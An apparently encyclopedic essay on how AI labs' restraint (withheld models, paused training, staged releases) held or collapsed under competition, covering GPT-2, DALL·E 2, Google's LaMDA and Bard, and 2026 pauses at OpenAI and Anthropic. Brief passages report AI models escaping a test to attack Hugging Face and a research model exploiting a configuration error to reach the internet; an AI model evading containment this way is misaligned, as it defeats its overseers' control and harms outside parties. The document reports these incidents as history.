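# How AI companies' restraint has held or collapsed under competitive pressure

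## What counts as an AI lab holding back

AI companies sometimes decline to build or sell something that they could, because they think it might do harm. Since 2019 they have withheld finished models, postponed training runs, refused some police and military uses of their technology and kept quiet about how their systems work. They kept to some of these decisions for years and reversed others within months, often soon after a rival acted. Law has played a small part so far. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage the risks remained voluntary, which leaves companies free to abandon them. It counted 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a safety framework, which is a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards it must then have.

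Restraint is a company's choice not to train, release or sell something it could, for reasons that include risk to others or to its own reputation. Holding a model back because it does not work yet, or because there are no chips to run it on, is therefore not restraint. Reputation counts as a reason because companies usually fear both doing harm and looking careless, and outsiders can seldom separate the two. Most restraint so far has been unilateral, meaning that one company acts without any agreement that others will do the same. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in August 2026 that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

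### The companies

Four companies account for most of the cases. OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, makes ChatGPT. Google bought the laboratory DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its own AI researchers in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and later built its Bing chatbot on an OpenAI model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. All four work on or sell frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached.

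The four companies compete, but they also share money and people. Google has put billions of dollars into Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest in it too, so each has a financial interest in a competitor. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all had posts at OpenAI when they wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which analyses the danger of AI companies racing one another, and Askell later joined Anthropic. The four companies also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, calls the forum laudable and thinks that working together can reduce hostility between labs. But Felstead also warns that, whatever the companies say in public about safety, they have a commercial incentive to beat their competitors, in a market of multi-billion-dollar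 valuations and ever-growing pay packages for leading researchers. Anthropic now answers to public shareholders as well. It joined the stock market on 19 November 2026 after raising $81 billion in the largest initial share sale on record, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

### Training, release, use and publication

A lab can hold back at four different points, and each has its own costs.

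A lab can hold back training, so that the model never exists or exists later, and the lab's own progress slows. OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Anthropic has put off pretraining, an earlier and more expensive stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Under a newer measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on stronger ones, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. This also counts as holding back training because it delays the next model.

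An AI lab can train a model and not release it, though its own staff may still use it every day. It can also stage the release, giving access to a few users or offering a weaker version first and widening access later. A milder form of restraint is to release the model with added safeguards. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies released models in 2025 only with extra protections, because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

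A lab can sell a model but rule out certain uses, by refusing particular customers or by forbidding some purposes in its contracts. The lab loses revenue by doing so. Askell and colleagues give the example of a company that declines to build a kind of face recognition because the technology may undermine civil liberties.

A lab can also decline to publish its code, its training methods, or its weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. Motives are hardest to read in this case, because keeping a method secret from criminals also keeps it secret from competitors. Anthropic's stated reasons for redacting parts of its public risk reports include both public safety and intellectual property (Anthropic, 2026).

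A promise may cover more than one of these. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a commitment not to "train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But labs are often strict at one point and loose at another, as OpenAI was in the late summer of 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in August the company concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's own framework committed it to pausing development at that level while it worked out further safeguards, and it paused some training. By early September it was rolling out GPT-6 Astra to customers, the first time it had released a model with that rating (Fortune, 2026).

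Pausing training while releasing a model can be consistent, because the two carry different risks. The pause dealt with what models might do inside OpenAI's own research systems, where they run code and use tools. It came weeks after two OpenAI models had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Release creates a risk of misuse by customers, whom a company can screen and whose requests it can filter. There is probably a financial incentive too, since a released model earns revenue at once, while a training run takes months to pay back its expense. A lab can also do the opposite, training at full speed without releasing the results. This gives the public some protection from misuse, but the lab has not slowed down, and its lead over competitors may grow.

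News reports do not always distinguish between pausing a model's release and delaying its training. On 30 November 2026 Amodei published an essay on slowing AI development. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, whereas Lotz and Ortutay reported that it had delayed the training of its next one. Both reports may be right, since Amodei announced several measures at once, but they describe different acts. Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the training delay left every current Claude model on sale.

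### Why competition might erode restraint, and why it might not

Suppose several companies are building similar systems, and the first to finish gains the most. Careful testing takes time, so one company cuts its testing to improve its chances of leading, and the others cut theirs to catch up. Each ends up in roughly the same position as before, with a riskier product. Askell and colleagues class this race to the bottom as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would do better if they all cooperated, but each expects to do better by defecting. This can happen even if every company cares about safety. Anthropic used a version of this argument when it loosened its own commitments in February 2026. It wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that if one developer paused while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the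 pace". It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

The argument depends on a real advantage from being first, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge. They present their work as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, not a forecast. In many markets latecomers do better, because they can copy the leader's research and see which products people want. Companies in those markets gain less from speed, and so less from cutting corners. Formal models of AI races make the same dependence on first-mover advantage explicit.

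Other industries race without becoming steadily more dangerous. Drug companies gain a great deal by reaching the market early, yet they do not sacrifice safety to do so. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers penalize a firm for its failures. The same pressures act on AI companies. A chatbot that behaves badly in public damages its maker's reputation, people it injures can sue, and a hospital will not knowingly buy a system it cannot trust. But these pressures are all weaker than in the drug industry. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, and much of the harm might fall on people who never bought it. No company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so beyond that size the threat of a lawsuit deters very little. Market pressure should therefore work best against visible, embarrassing failures and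 worst against rare, enormous ones.

Anthropic also hopes for what it calls a race to the top, in which one company's good safety practice pushes its rivals to match it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives hiring as an example. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says that after a few such conversations those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei concedes that although a leading company has more influence on the others, being ahead speeds up the whole field.

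The hiring story is a chief executive's recollection and includes no figures. The spread of safety frameworks is better evidence. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and by its own account OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta took 17 months, and the essay seems right to object more broadly that pressure on companies to be safer does not ensure that every relevant company becomes safe enough. Imitation can also weaken safety commitments. When Anthropic rewrote its framework in 2026, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, raised the concern that other companies would treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

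### Telling competition from other causes

To find out which of these forces won in a given case, one has to ask the same things each time:

- What did the company hold back, and what reason did it give?
- What did a rival do?
- How long did it take the company to reverse course, if it ever did?
- What shows that competition caused the reversal? The company may simply have finished the product, built new safeguards or changed its view of the risk.

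The hard part is usually establishing whether competition caused a lab to abandon its restraint. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company then tightened its security, had teams of AI agents try to break out, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. Its rivals remained active during the pause, but the new safeguards are enough to explain the restart. The evidence that competition mattered is more direct in Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The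 remark is not conclusive, because it is more comfortable for a company to blame its rivals than to say it wanted the revenue.

Timing alone is weak evidence that competition caused a reversal, because the leading labs launch products so often that almost any reversal will follow a rival's launch. The evidence is stronger if the company cut short a review, released a model with protections it had earlier called inadequate, or if people inside the company were discussing the rival at the time.

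The reasons companies give for holding back deserve the same scrutiny. Amodei said Anthropic delayed training to meet a higher standard of safety, not because of a security incident. Outsiders cannot check whether the run would otherwise have started in November. Visible costs are more persuasive, such as the roughly 20% that OpenAI estimated its new monitoring adds to the computing bill for the model activity it covers. Where restraint lasted, it also matters whether anyone was competing for the same customers, since a company gives up little by refusing a sale that no rival is trying to make.

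### From 2019 to December 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version until November. Amazon and Microsoft ruled out selling face recognition to American police in June 2020, Amazon initially for one year. Google demonstrated a chatbot, LaMDA, in May 2021 without opening it to the public. OpenAI gave a limited group access to its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022, opened it to everyone in September and launched ChatGPT on 30 November. In February 2023 Google announced its chatbot Bard and Microsoft launched the Bing chatbot, one day apart. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and its release of Claude 3 in March 2024 started a dispute over whether it had promised not to advance the frontier. OpenAI previewed a voice-cloning model that month and limited access to a few partners. In February 2025 Google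 dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, and in April OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Anthropic removed its pledge to pause on 24 February 2026 and within months was restricting its Claude Mythos model to selected organisations. On 7 August OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, possibly the first time a frontier lab had done so over cyber risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It disclosed a two-week training pause on 18 August, began releasing Astra in early September, stopped training its most capable models later that month and resumed on 1 October. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January 2027, and it had not begun by early December.

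## OpenAI's limited releases of GPT-2 and DALL·E 2

OpenAI first withheld a finished model, GPT-2, in February 2019. GPT-2 was a language model trained to predict the next word in a text, and by doing this repeatedly it could extend a short prompt into several coherent paragraphs. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count roughly measures a model's size. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the abuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts, spam and phishing. On 14 February, OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the larger versions, the dataset and the training code.

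OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that some researchers could reproduce and publish the results. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what such systems might do.

*Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on interviews, traces how OpenAI decided to limit the release of GPT-2. A senior member of OpenAI, under the pseudonym Cameron, recalled people urging the company not to release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018. Cameron also remembered generating fake news about Brexit on a laptop in an airport around the turn of the year and being startled by how good the output had become. In January 2019, Google researchers blogged about a related system and listed writing long, realistic articles among its exciting applications. OpenAI staff concluded that others were about to announce the same ability,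 and they wanted to frame the discussion first. Competition therefore helped shape the limited release from the start.

### Four sizes in nine months

In May OpenAI named its approach "staged release," meaning it would publish larger versions one at a time and study the effects of each before publishing the next. It also gave selected outside researchers access to the models it was holding back. Meanwhile, other groups were building their own models.

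| 2019 | Version OpenAI released | Comparable models from others |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million | Grover: smaller versions public, largest on request |
| August | 774 million | OpenGPT-2: 1.5 billion, public. Nvidia's Megatron: 8.3 billion, code only |
| September | | Salesforce's CTRL: 1.6 billion, public. Largest Grover made public |
| November | 1.5 billion | |

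Early accounts give the two smallest models as 117 and 345 million parameters, a counting error that OpenAI later corrected.

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, built Grover in about two months. They designed it to write fake news so that they could learn to detect it. They withheld the largest version from the public, partly out of deference to people who thought such models dangerous, but published the code for training it. Any researcher could get the model by emailing the lead author, Rowan Zellers, who told Shevlane that he would look up the sender's name on Google. Unlike OpenAI, Zellers thought the danger lay in withholding a model from researchers, because they could not build defences against a model they could not study.

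Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, explained to him how propagandists might use it, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing. A call with a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that works on the safety of far more advanced AI, changed his mind. The researcher granted that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but argued that labs would one day need to be able to take their time over a dangerous system without others punishing them for it. Leahy did not want to be the famous first case of breaking that norm. His copy also proved much weaker than the original. He reasoned in an *Addendum* that it might still save someone computing power in building a better model, and he kept it back.

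The next group to replicate GPT-2 went ahead and released its model. On 22 August, two days after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter version, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues announced in *OpenGPT-2* a 1.5-billion-parameter model that anyone could download. They wrote that two master's students with no experience of language modelling had built it by adapting Grover's code, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that delaying release works only if a model is hard to copy, and that GPT-2 clearly was not.

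Both the Grover team and the Brown University students who made OpenGPT-2 had wanted to study GPT-2 itself, and built their own models after failing to get adequate access. OpenAI's tight limits on researchers therefore led to some of the copies that undermined its limits on everyone else. Google's cloud division gave free computing to the Brown students and to Leahy, who valued his share at about $43,000. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students, told Shevlane that Google wanted published work that showed off its own chips, on which such models were then easier to train than on Nvidia's. Nvidia soon published code for training them on its hardware. The competition here was between two chip suppliers, for whom inexpensive replication of GPT-2 was good advertising, rather than between labs trying to beat OpenAI to a product.

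Several companies followed OpenAI's lead. Hugging Face, which then made a chatbot, said it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator, although it thought OpenAI overestimated the danger. Shevlane judges staged release a partial success, and estimates that about four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2.

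### Why OpenAI released the full model

OpenAI published the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 on 5 November 2019, 75 days after the Brown students published theirs. It gave safety reasons for the release, reporting that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its partners at Cornell University had also asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The largest model scored 6.91 and the one already public scored 6.72, so the extra risk looked small.

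Other findings pointed the opposite way. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI had looked for misuse by monitoring public forums, where the people discussing it mostly lacked the skill to attempt it. They conceded that this method would miss governments and sophisticated criminals, the groups best able to run a disinformation campaign.

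The dates suggest that outside models did not simply force OpenAI to release the full model. When OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model in August, two days before OpenGPT-2 appeared, it wrote that it planned to publish the full one "in a few months". In November it said it had kept to its plan even though others had released larger models since August.

But that plan had taken replication into account from the beginning. In May OpenAI said it had decided to release its 355-million-parameter model partly because many groups could already train something like it. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could reproduce the results whatever OpenAI did. Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models contributed to the final release.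 The copies had also been public for weeks without visible harm, so some of the reassurance OpenAI cited came from people who had not withheld their models as it had.

Outside models probably did help end the restraint, because once people could download an equivalent, keeping the original private protected almost no one. They didn't threaten OpenAI's business, since it sold no language model in 2019 and had no customers to lose. Dropping the restraint differed from a race to the bottom because the precaution had already stopped doing much good.

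### Publicity or precedent

Many AI researchers thought the caution was a way of promoting the model. GPT-2 was a scaled-up version of known methods, and some of its gains on standard tests were small. Some researchers complained that journalists had tried it before scientists could. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, criticised OpenAI that February for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and whose staff had released Grover in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Shevlane suggests that this suspicion is hard to dispel because a powerful new ability usually brings both scientific credit and risk, so a lab that warns of the risk also seems to be claiming the credit.

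Defenders of the limited release of GPT-2 say it was meant to set a precedent. Clark told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if none existed, someone had to create them. Cameron said more bluntly that withholding GPT-2 was partly symbolic, and that labs that did not start changing their habits when it looked like a joke would not be ready when it mattered. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, also defended the choice, arguing that AI research has to weigh how people might misuse what it releases.

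Both accounts can be true. If participants remember correctly, they discussed the midterms before any announcement, so it is hard to believe that OpenAI invented the worry for the press. But the publicity undermined the restraint. Leahy said the mystique around GPT-2 was part of what made copying it attractive.

The precedent took hold mainly inside companies. Over the next year, Facebook and Microsoft held back some language models or parts of them, and Cameron attributed Nvidia's decision to publish code without weights to fear of bad press. Companies have review procedures and public relations staff, and can tell employees not to publish, which universities mostly cannot do. Two students released the first full-size public copy of GPT-2. The danger also did not arrive when expected. Willison noted in *GPT-2 five years later* (2024) that anyone could by then train a model of GPT-2's class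 for about $20. He linked to an essay in which Clark reflected on the episode and on how easy it is to be right about a risk and wrong about its timing.

### DALL·E 2 and the image generators of 2022

Three years later, OpenAI had a product to protect in DALL·E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. In spring 2022 it gave access to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, then to 1,000 more people a week from a waitlist. Filters blocked images of public figures and violent or sexual content, and OpenAI kept the model's weights private.

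Google restricted its image generators more than OpenAI did. It published papers on Imagen in May 2022 and Parti in June, but released neither the models nor a public demonstration. Its researchers cited possible misuse and the stereotypes and offensive material that such models learn from web training data. Google was also keeping its chatbot from the public at the time.

The start-up Stability AI then gave away a comparable system, Stable Diffusion. It too began with a staged release, first to just over a thousand researchers, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), which noted that the model lacked DALL·E 2's block on public figures. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the weights leaked only 12 days after Stability AI first offered hosted access. The official public release came on 22 August. In *Stable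 Diffusion is a really big deal*, Willison (2022) wrote that the crucial difference from DALL·E was that Stability AI had released "the whole thing", which people could run on their own computers. The release had a safety filter on by default, but users could adjust it, and the licence made them responsible for ethical use (Stability AI, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*).

On 28 September, 37 days later, OpenAI removed its waitlist. It explained the decision in *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) by saying that months of real use had helped it make its filters more robust and build new ways to detect and stop misuse. It did not mention rivals. It also gave no figures for the improvement, so an outsider cannot tell whether the filters became good enough in September or were already good enough in July.

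OpenAI dropped the DALL·E 2 waitlist 37 days after Stable Diffusion's public release, but its largest expansion of access had begun 33 days before that release. On 20 July, OpenAI announced in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) that it would invite a million people from the waitlist within weeks and sell them extra images. At the earlier rate of 1,000 people a week, admitting that many would have taken 19 years. More than 1.5 million people were already using DALL·E when the waitlist ended in late September. Stable Diffusion cannot explain the July decision, although OpenAI could see competition coming by then, since another image generator, Midjourney, had opened to the public that month.

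Competition from Stable Diffusion may well have led OpenAI to end the DALL·E 2 waitlist sooner, since customers kept waiting could get a similar product free. On the day the waitlist ended, a commenter quoted in *DALL-E Now Available Without Waitlist* (2022) already thought DALL·E had "missed the boat". But this explanation is an inference from OpenAI's commercial position, and no admission like Cameron's about GPT-2 supports it. OpenAI also gave up only part of its restraint. It still filtered sexual and violent images and did not publish the model's weights, though Stability AI had published Stable Diffusion's.

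Google also faced competition from Stable Diffusion during those weeks, but it kept both its models closed. It did not let the public try Imagen until November, and then only through a demo app that accepted a narrow range of requests. Stable Diffusion had weakened the argument that keeping models closed prevents harm as much for Google as for OpenAI, but Google was not yet selling an image generator and had no paying users to lose.

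## Google's unreleased chatbot and the launch of Bard

Google held back its chatbot much as it held back Imagen, but it had the chatbot for longer and stood to lose more by releasing it. Its researchers described a working version in January 2020, almost three years before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but Google gave the public only a few tightly controlled demonstrations in that time. Then, 68 days after ChatGPT launched, Google announced Bard, a chatbot for the general public. Journalists obtained slides, recordings and internal messages from those weeks, so there is better evidence about why Google changed course than there is for GPT-2 or DALL·E 2.

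### From Meena to LaMDA

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer working on YouTube, started the chatbot as a side project in about 2018. Under its first name, Meena, it had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversation. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes tests in which people judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation so far. "I don't know" makes sense almost anywhere but isn't specific. Meena averaged 79% on the two tests, 23 points above existing chatbots, while people scored 86%. Neither test measured whether a reply was true or offensive.

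Google did not let outsiders try Meena. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) gave safety and bias as the reasons in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, and said Google might give researchers the model itself in the coming months. The team wanted at least a limited release, like OpenAI's release of GPT-2. Google's leaders rejected the idea because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, Meena's product manager until 2020. His account appeared in a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Fox Business ran as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*.

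Noam Shazeer then joined the project. He had helped invent the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and nearly every other large language model. The team renamed the chatbot LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications, and enlarged it to 137 billion parameters, about 50 times Meena's size. In May 2021 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, showed an audience two prerecorded conversations in which LaMDA answered as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane.

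De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to let outside researchers use the chatbot, then to build it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used each month, and later to open a public demonstration. The Assistant team ran some experiments, but executives kept refusing to release anything. Pichai personally asked the two to stay but did not promise a launch. They left in late 2021 and founded the company behind Character.AI, which lets people talk to chatbots playing famous figures. Fox Business quoted Shazeer as saying afterwards that they had decided "we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

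Because of its restraint, Google had lost two of the people best able to build the product and gained a competitor. It later paid a reported $2.7 billion to bring Shazeer back with a team of researchers. Less than two years after that, in June 2026, Shazeer announced that he was moving to OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026).

Google may have come close to releasing a chatbot in 2022. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said the company considered launching a version of LaMDA at its May conference but dropped the plan when his conclusion that the chatbot was sentient began to cause internal arguments. Google fired Lemoine after he published his conversations with LaMDA, and no one else has publicly confirmed his account. In August, Google began letting users try LaMDA through an app called AI Test Kitchen, which offered a set of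 structured scenarios but no open-ended conversation, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*.

### Safety, reputation and advertising

Google's researchers documented LaMDA's faults ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, found that making the model larger improved the quality of its conversation but did much less for its safety or accuracy. To address this, they used paid workers' safety labels to train a filter that discarded unsafe answers before users saw them, and they taught the model to consult a search engine, a calculator and a translator. Both remedies helped significantly, but LaMDA still scored below people on safety and on how often reliable sources supported its factual claims. The researchers called the work on measuring safety "very early". Google did not yet need to excuse falling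 behind a rival's launch, so these statements are good evidence that the worry about LaMDA's faults was sincere.

Google's leaders also remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. Within a day, users had gotten it to praise Hitler, and Microsoft withdrew it. Nemade told Kantrowitz, in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, that Tay and fear of bad publicity were the main things that kept Google from releasing LaMDA.

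A chatbot could also hurt Google's search business. Advertising brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue, and people who get a complete answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on an advertisement. Grant and Metz of The New York Times reported that this made Google reluctant to replace search with a chatbot, and quoted a former employee, Amr Awadallah, who said the company had "a business model issue". Executives also worried that website owners would lose visitors if Google summarised their pages.

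These motives overlap, but some evidence helps tell them apart. The advertising problem would remain even if a chatbot never made a mistake, but it cannot explain why Google also withheld Imagen, an image generator that didn't threaten search advertising. That counts against the view of Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who left Google in 2022 and launched a competing chatbot the same week his comments appeared in The Washington Post's *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* (2023). "It's not that they were cautious," he said, arguing that Google had been protecting its revenue.

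Google seems to have held LaMDA back more to protect its reputation than to protect its advertising business. Letting a few dozen outside researchers use LaMDA would have endangered hardly anyone, but it could have led to embarrassing papers. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, said the company fired her in late 2020 after she refused to retract a paper on the risks of large language models. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. If Google had been worried only about harm to users, it would have had reason to welcome such research, but both the research and the chatbot could have hurt its image.

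Still, some of Google's caution sounded like a judgement about the public good. In early November 2022, four weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, told the Associated Press that the company did not yet want to let people generate material in bulk without controls. He doubted that it would be "responsible for us to be the people driving that" (O'Brien, 2023, *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*).

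### The code red

At an all-hands meeting in December 2022, Google's staff asked whether the company had missed an opportunity, since it had long had LaMDA. Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that Google faced far more "reputational risk" than a start-up and was therefore moving "more conservatively". He said the technology was not ready for a broad launch. Factual accuracy mattered most in search-like products, he said, while bias, toxicity and safety mattered most in others. Pichai told staff that Google had to be "bold and responsible" and had a lot planned for 2023. CNBC reported these remarks, and Slashdot excerpted its report in *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* took the remarks to mean that the technology would stay mostly behind the scenes until Google could rely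 on it more.

But Google's leaders were already replacing the policy they were defending. Grant and Metz reported that same month that management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Pichai redirected numerous groups, and Google reassigned people from research, from its Trust and Safety department and from elsewhere to build and release new AI products before a conference in May. Every Google service with more than a billion users was to get generative AI within months, according to a Bloomberg report that The Decoder summarised. (Altman borrowed the phrase three years later. Fortune (2025) reported that he sent OpenAI's staff a "Code Red" memo when Google's Gemini models were gaining ground.)

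The New York Times followed in January 2023 with details from an internal slide presentation. A council of executives that included Dean and the chief legal officer had met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's launch to review planned products. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had given up their daily roles in 2019, returned for several meetings at Pichai's invitation and approved plans to add more chatbot features to search. Google planned to unveil more than 20 products in 2023.

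The slides also show that Google kept accuracy, safety and the removal of misinformation as priorities for a chatbot in search. It set a lower bar for other products, where it aimed to curb rather than prevent hateful, dangerous or misleading output. The main risks it listed were copyright, privacy and antitrust, all legal risks to Google itself. Through a fast-track process called the "Green Lane", Google pressed the staff who checked products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner, and it planned to let some teams conduct their own reviews. It would also "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted. Altman wrote on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and that OpenAI would keep lowering the risk it tolerated as its models grew more powerful.

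Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reports that Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, told her staff in December that a score of 80 or 85% on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, might be enough for a launch. The team might once have waited for 99%. Engineers still had to reach 100% on child safety, another of the measures Google uses to judge whether a product is ready. Gennai's remarks are the clearest evidence in this case that competition eroded a safety standard, because she gave the faster pace of releases as the reason for the compromise and did not argue that 85% was safe.

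Some outsiders thought Google was overreacting. Dexter Thillien, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, told the Associated Press that ChatGPT was too inaccurate, too out of date and too expensive to run to threaten Google's hold on search. If he was right, fear of a rival led Google to abandon much of its caution while the danger was still small.

### Bard's announcement and opening

Pichai announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented its new Bing. Bove (2023) reported in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* that Google gave Bard first to a group of "trusted testers" and promised to open it to the public "in the coming weeks". Google still released Bard in stages, but the planned testing period was much shorter than the years of internal testing before it.

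In a Google promotional clip, Bard wrongly said that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers pointed out that a telescope in Chile had taken one in 2004. On 8 February, as the error became widely known, Alphabet's shares fell by more than 7%, which cut the company's value by about $100 billion. Some of the fall probably reflected how well Microsoft's event had gone, but it still gave some support to Dean's warning about reputation. Google would have found the error if it had checked the claim before publishing the clip. Mollman (2023) described the demonstration as "demoralizing" and reported that unhappy staff questioned Pichai about the company's plans at another all-hands meeting on 2 March.

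Many Google employees had already tried Bard and disliked it, according to Bloomberg, which spoke to 18 current and former workers and saw internal documents. One tester called Bard "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third said its answers on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February, an employee posted a message that read "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch", which nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed. In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation concluding that Bard was not ready because it could do harm. Gennai overruled them, according to people familiar with the matter.

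Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added risks to the reviewers' list and passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams that applied its principles. In January, however, the responsible AI team had lost at least three people, including its head of governance and programs, in layoffs that cut about 12,000 jobs across the company.

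Bloomberg's sample probably leans towards critics, because testers look for faults and satisfied employees rarely contact reporters. Some staff thought Google had done enough checking and that Bard was safer than its competitors. One told The Washington Post that the 20 or so policy priorities Google drew up for Bard were "reasonably clear and relatively robust". But in her reply, Gennai does not dispute that reviewers advised against the launch and senior managers went ahead. She and her critics disagree about who made the decision and whether the added protections were enough.

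Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March, through a waitlist for people in the United States and Britain. It did so 111 days after ChatGPT's launch and 43 days after announcing Bard. Google had kept Meena and LaMDA closed for the 34 months between the first paper and ChatGPT's launch.

Google called Bard an "experiment" throughout. The label warned users about errors, but it also had a commercial purpose. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive a product's shortcomings if it was called an experiment. Google came close to confirming that competition had changed its timing. It said that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing products, and that because of the excitement about chatbots it wanted testers to have Bard even if it was not perfect. Google also said that LaMDA had become safer and more accurate over the years, but not that the model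 had passed a test in early 2023 that it had failed before.

### Tighter limits on publishing

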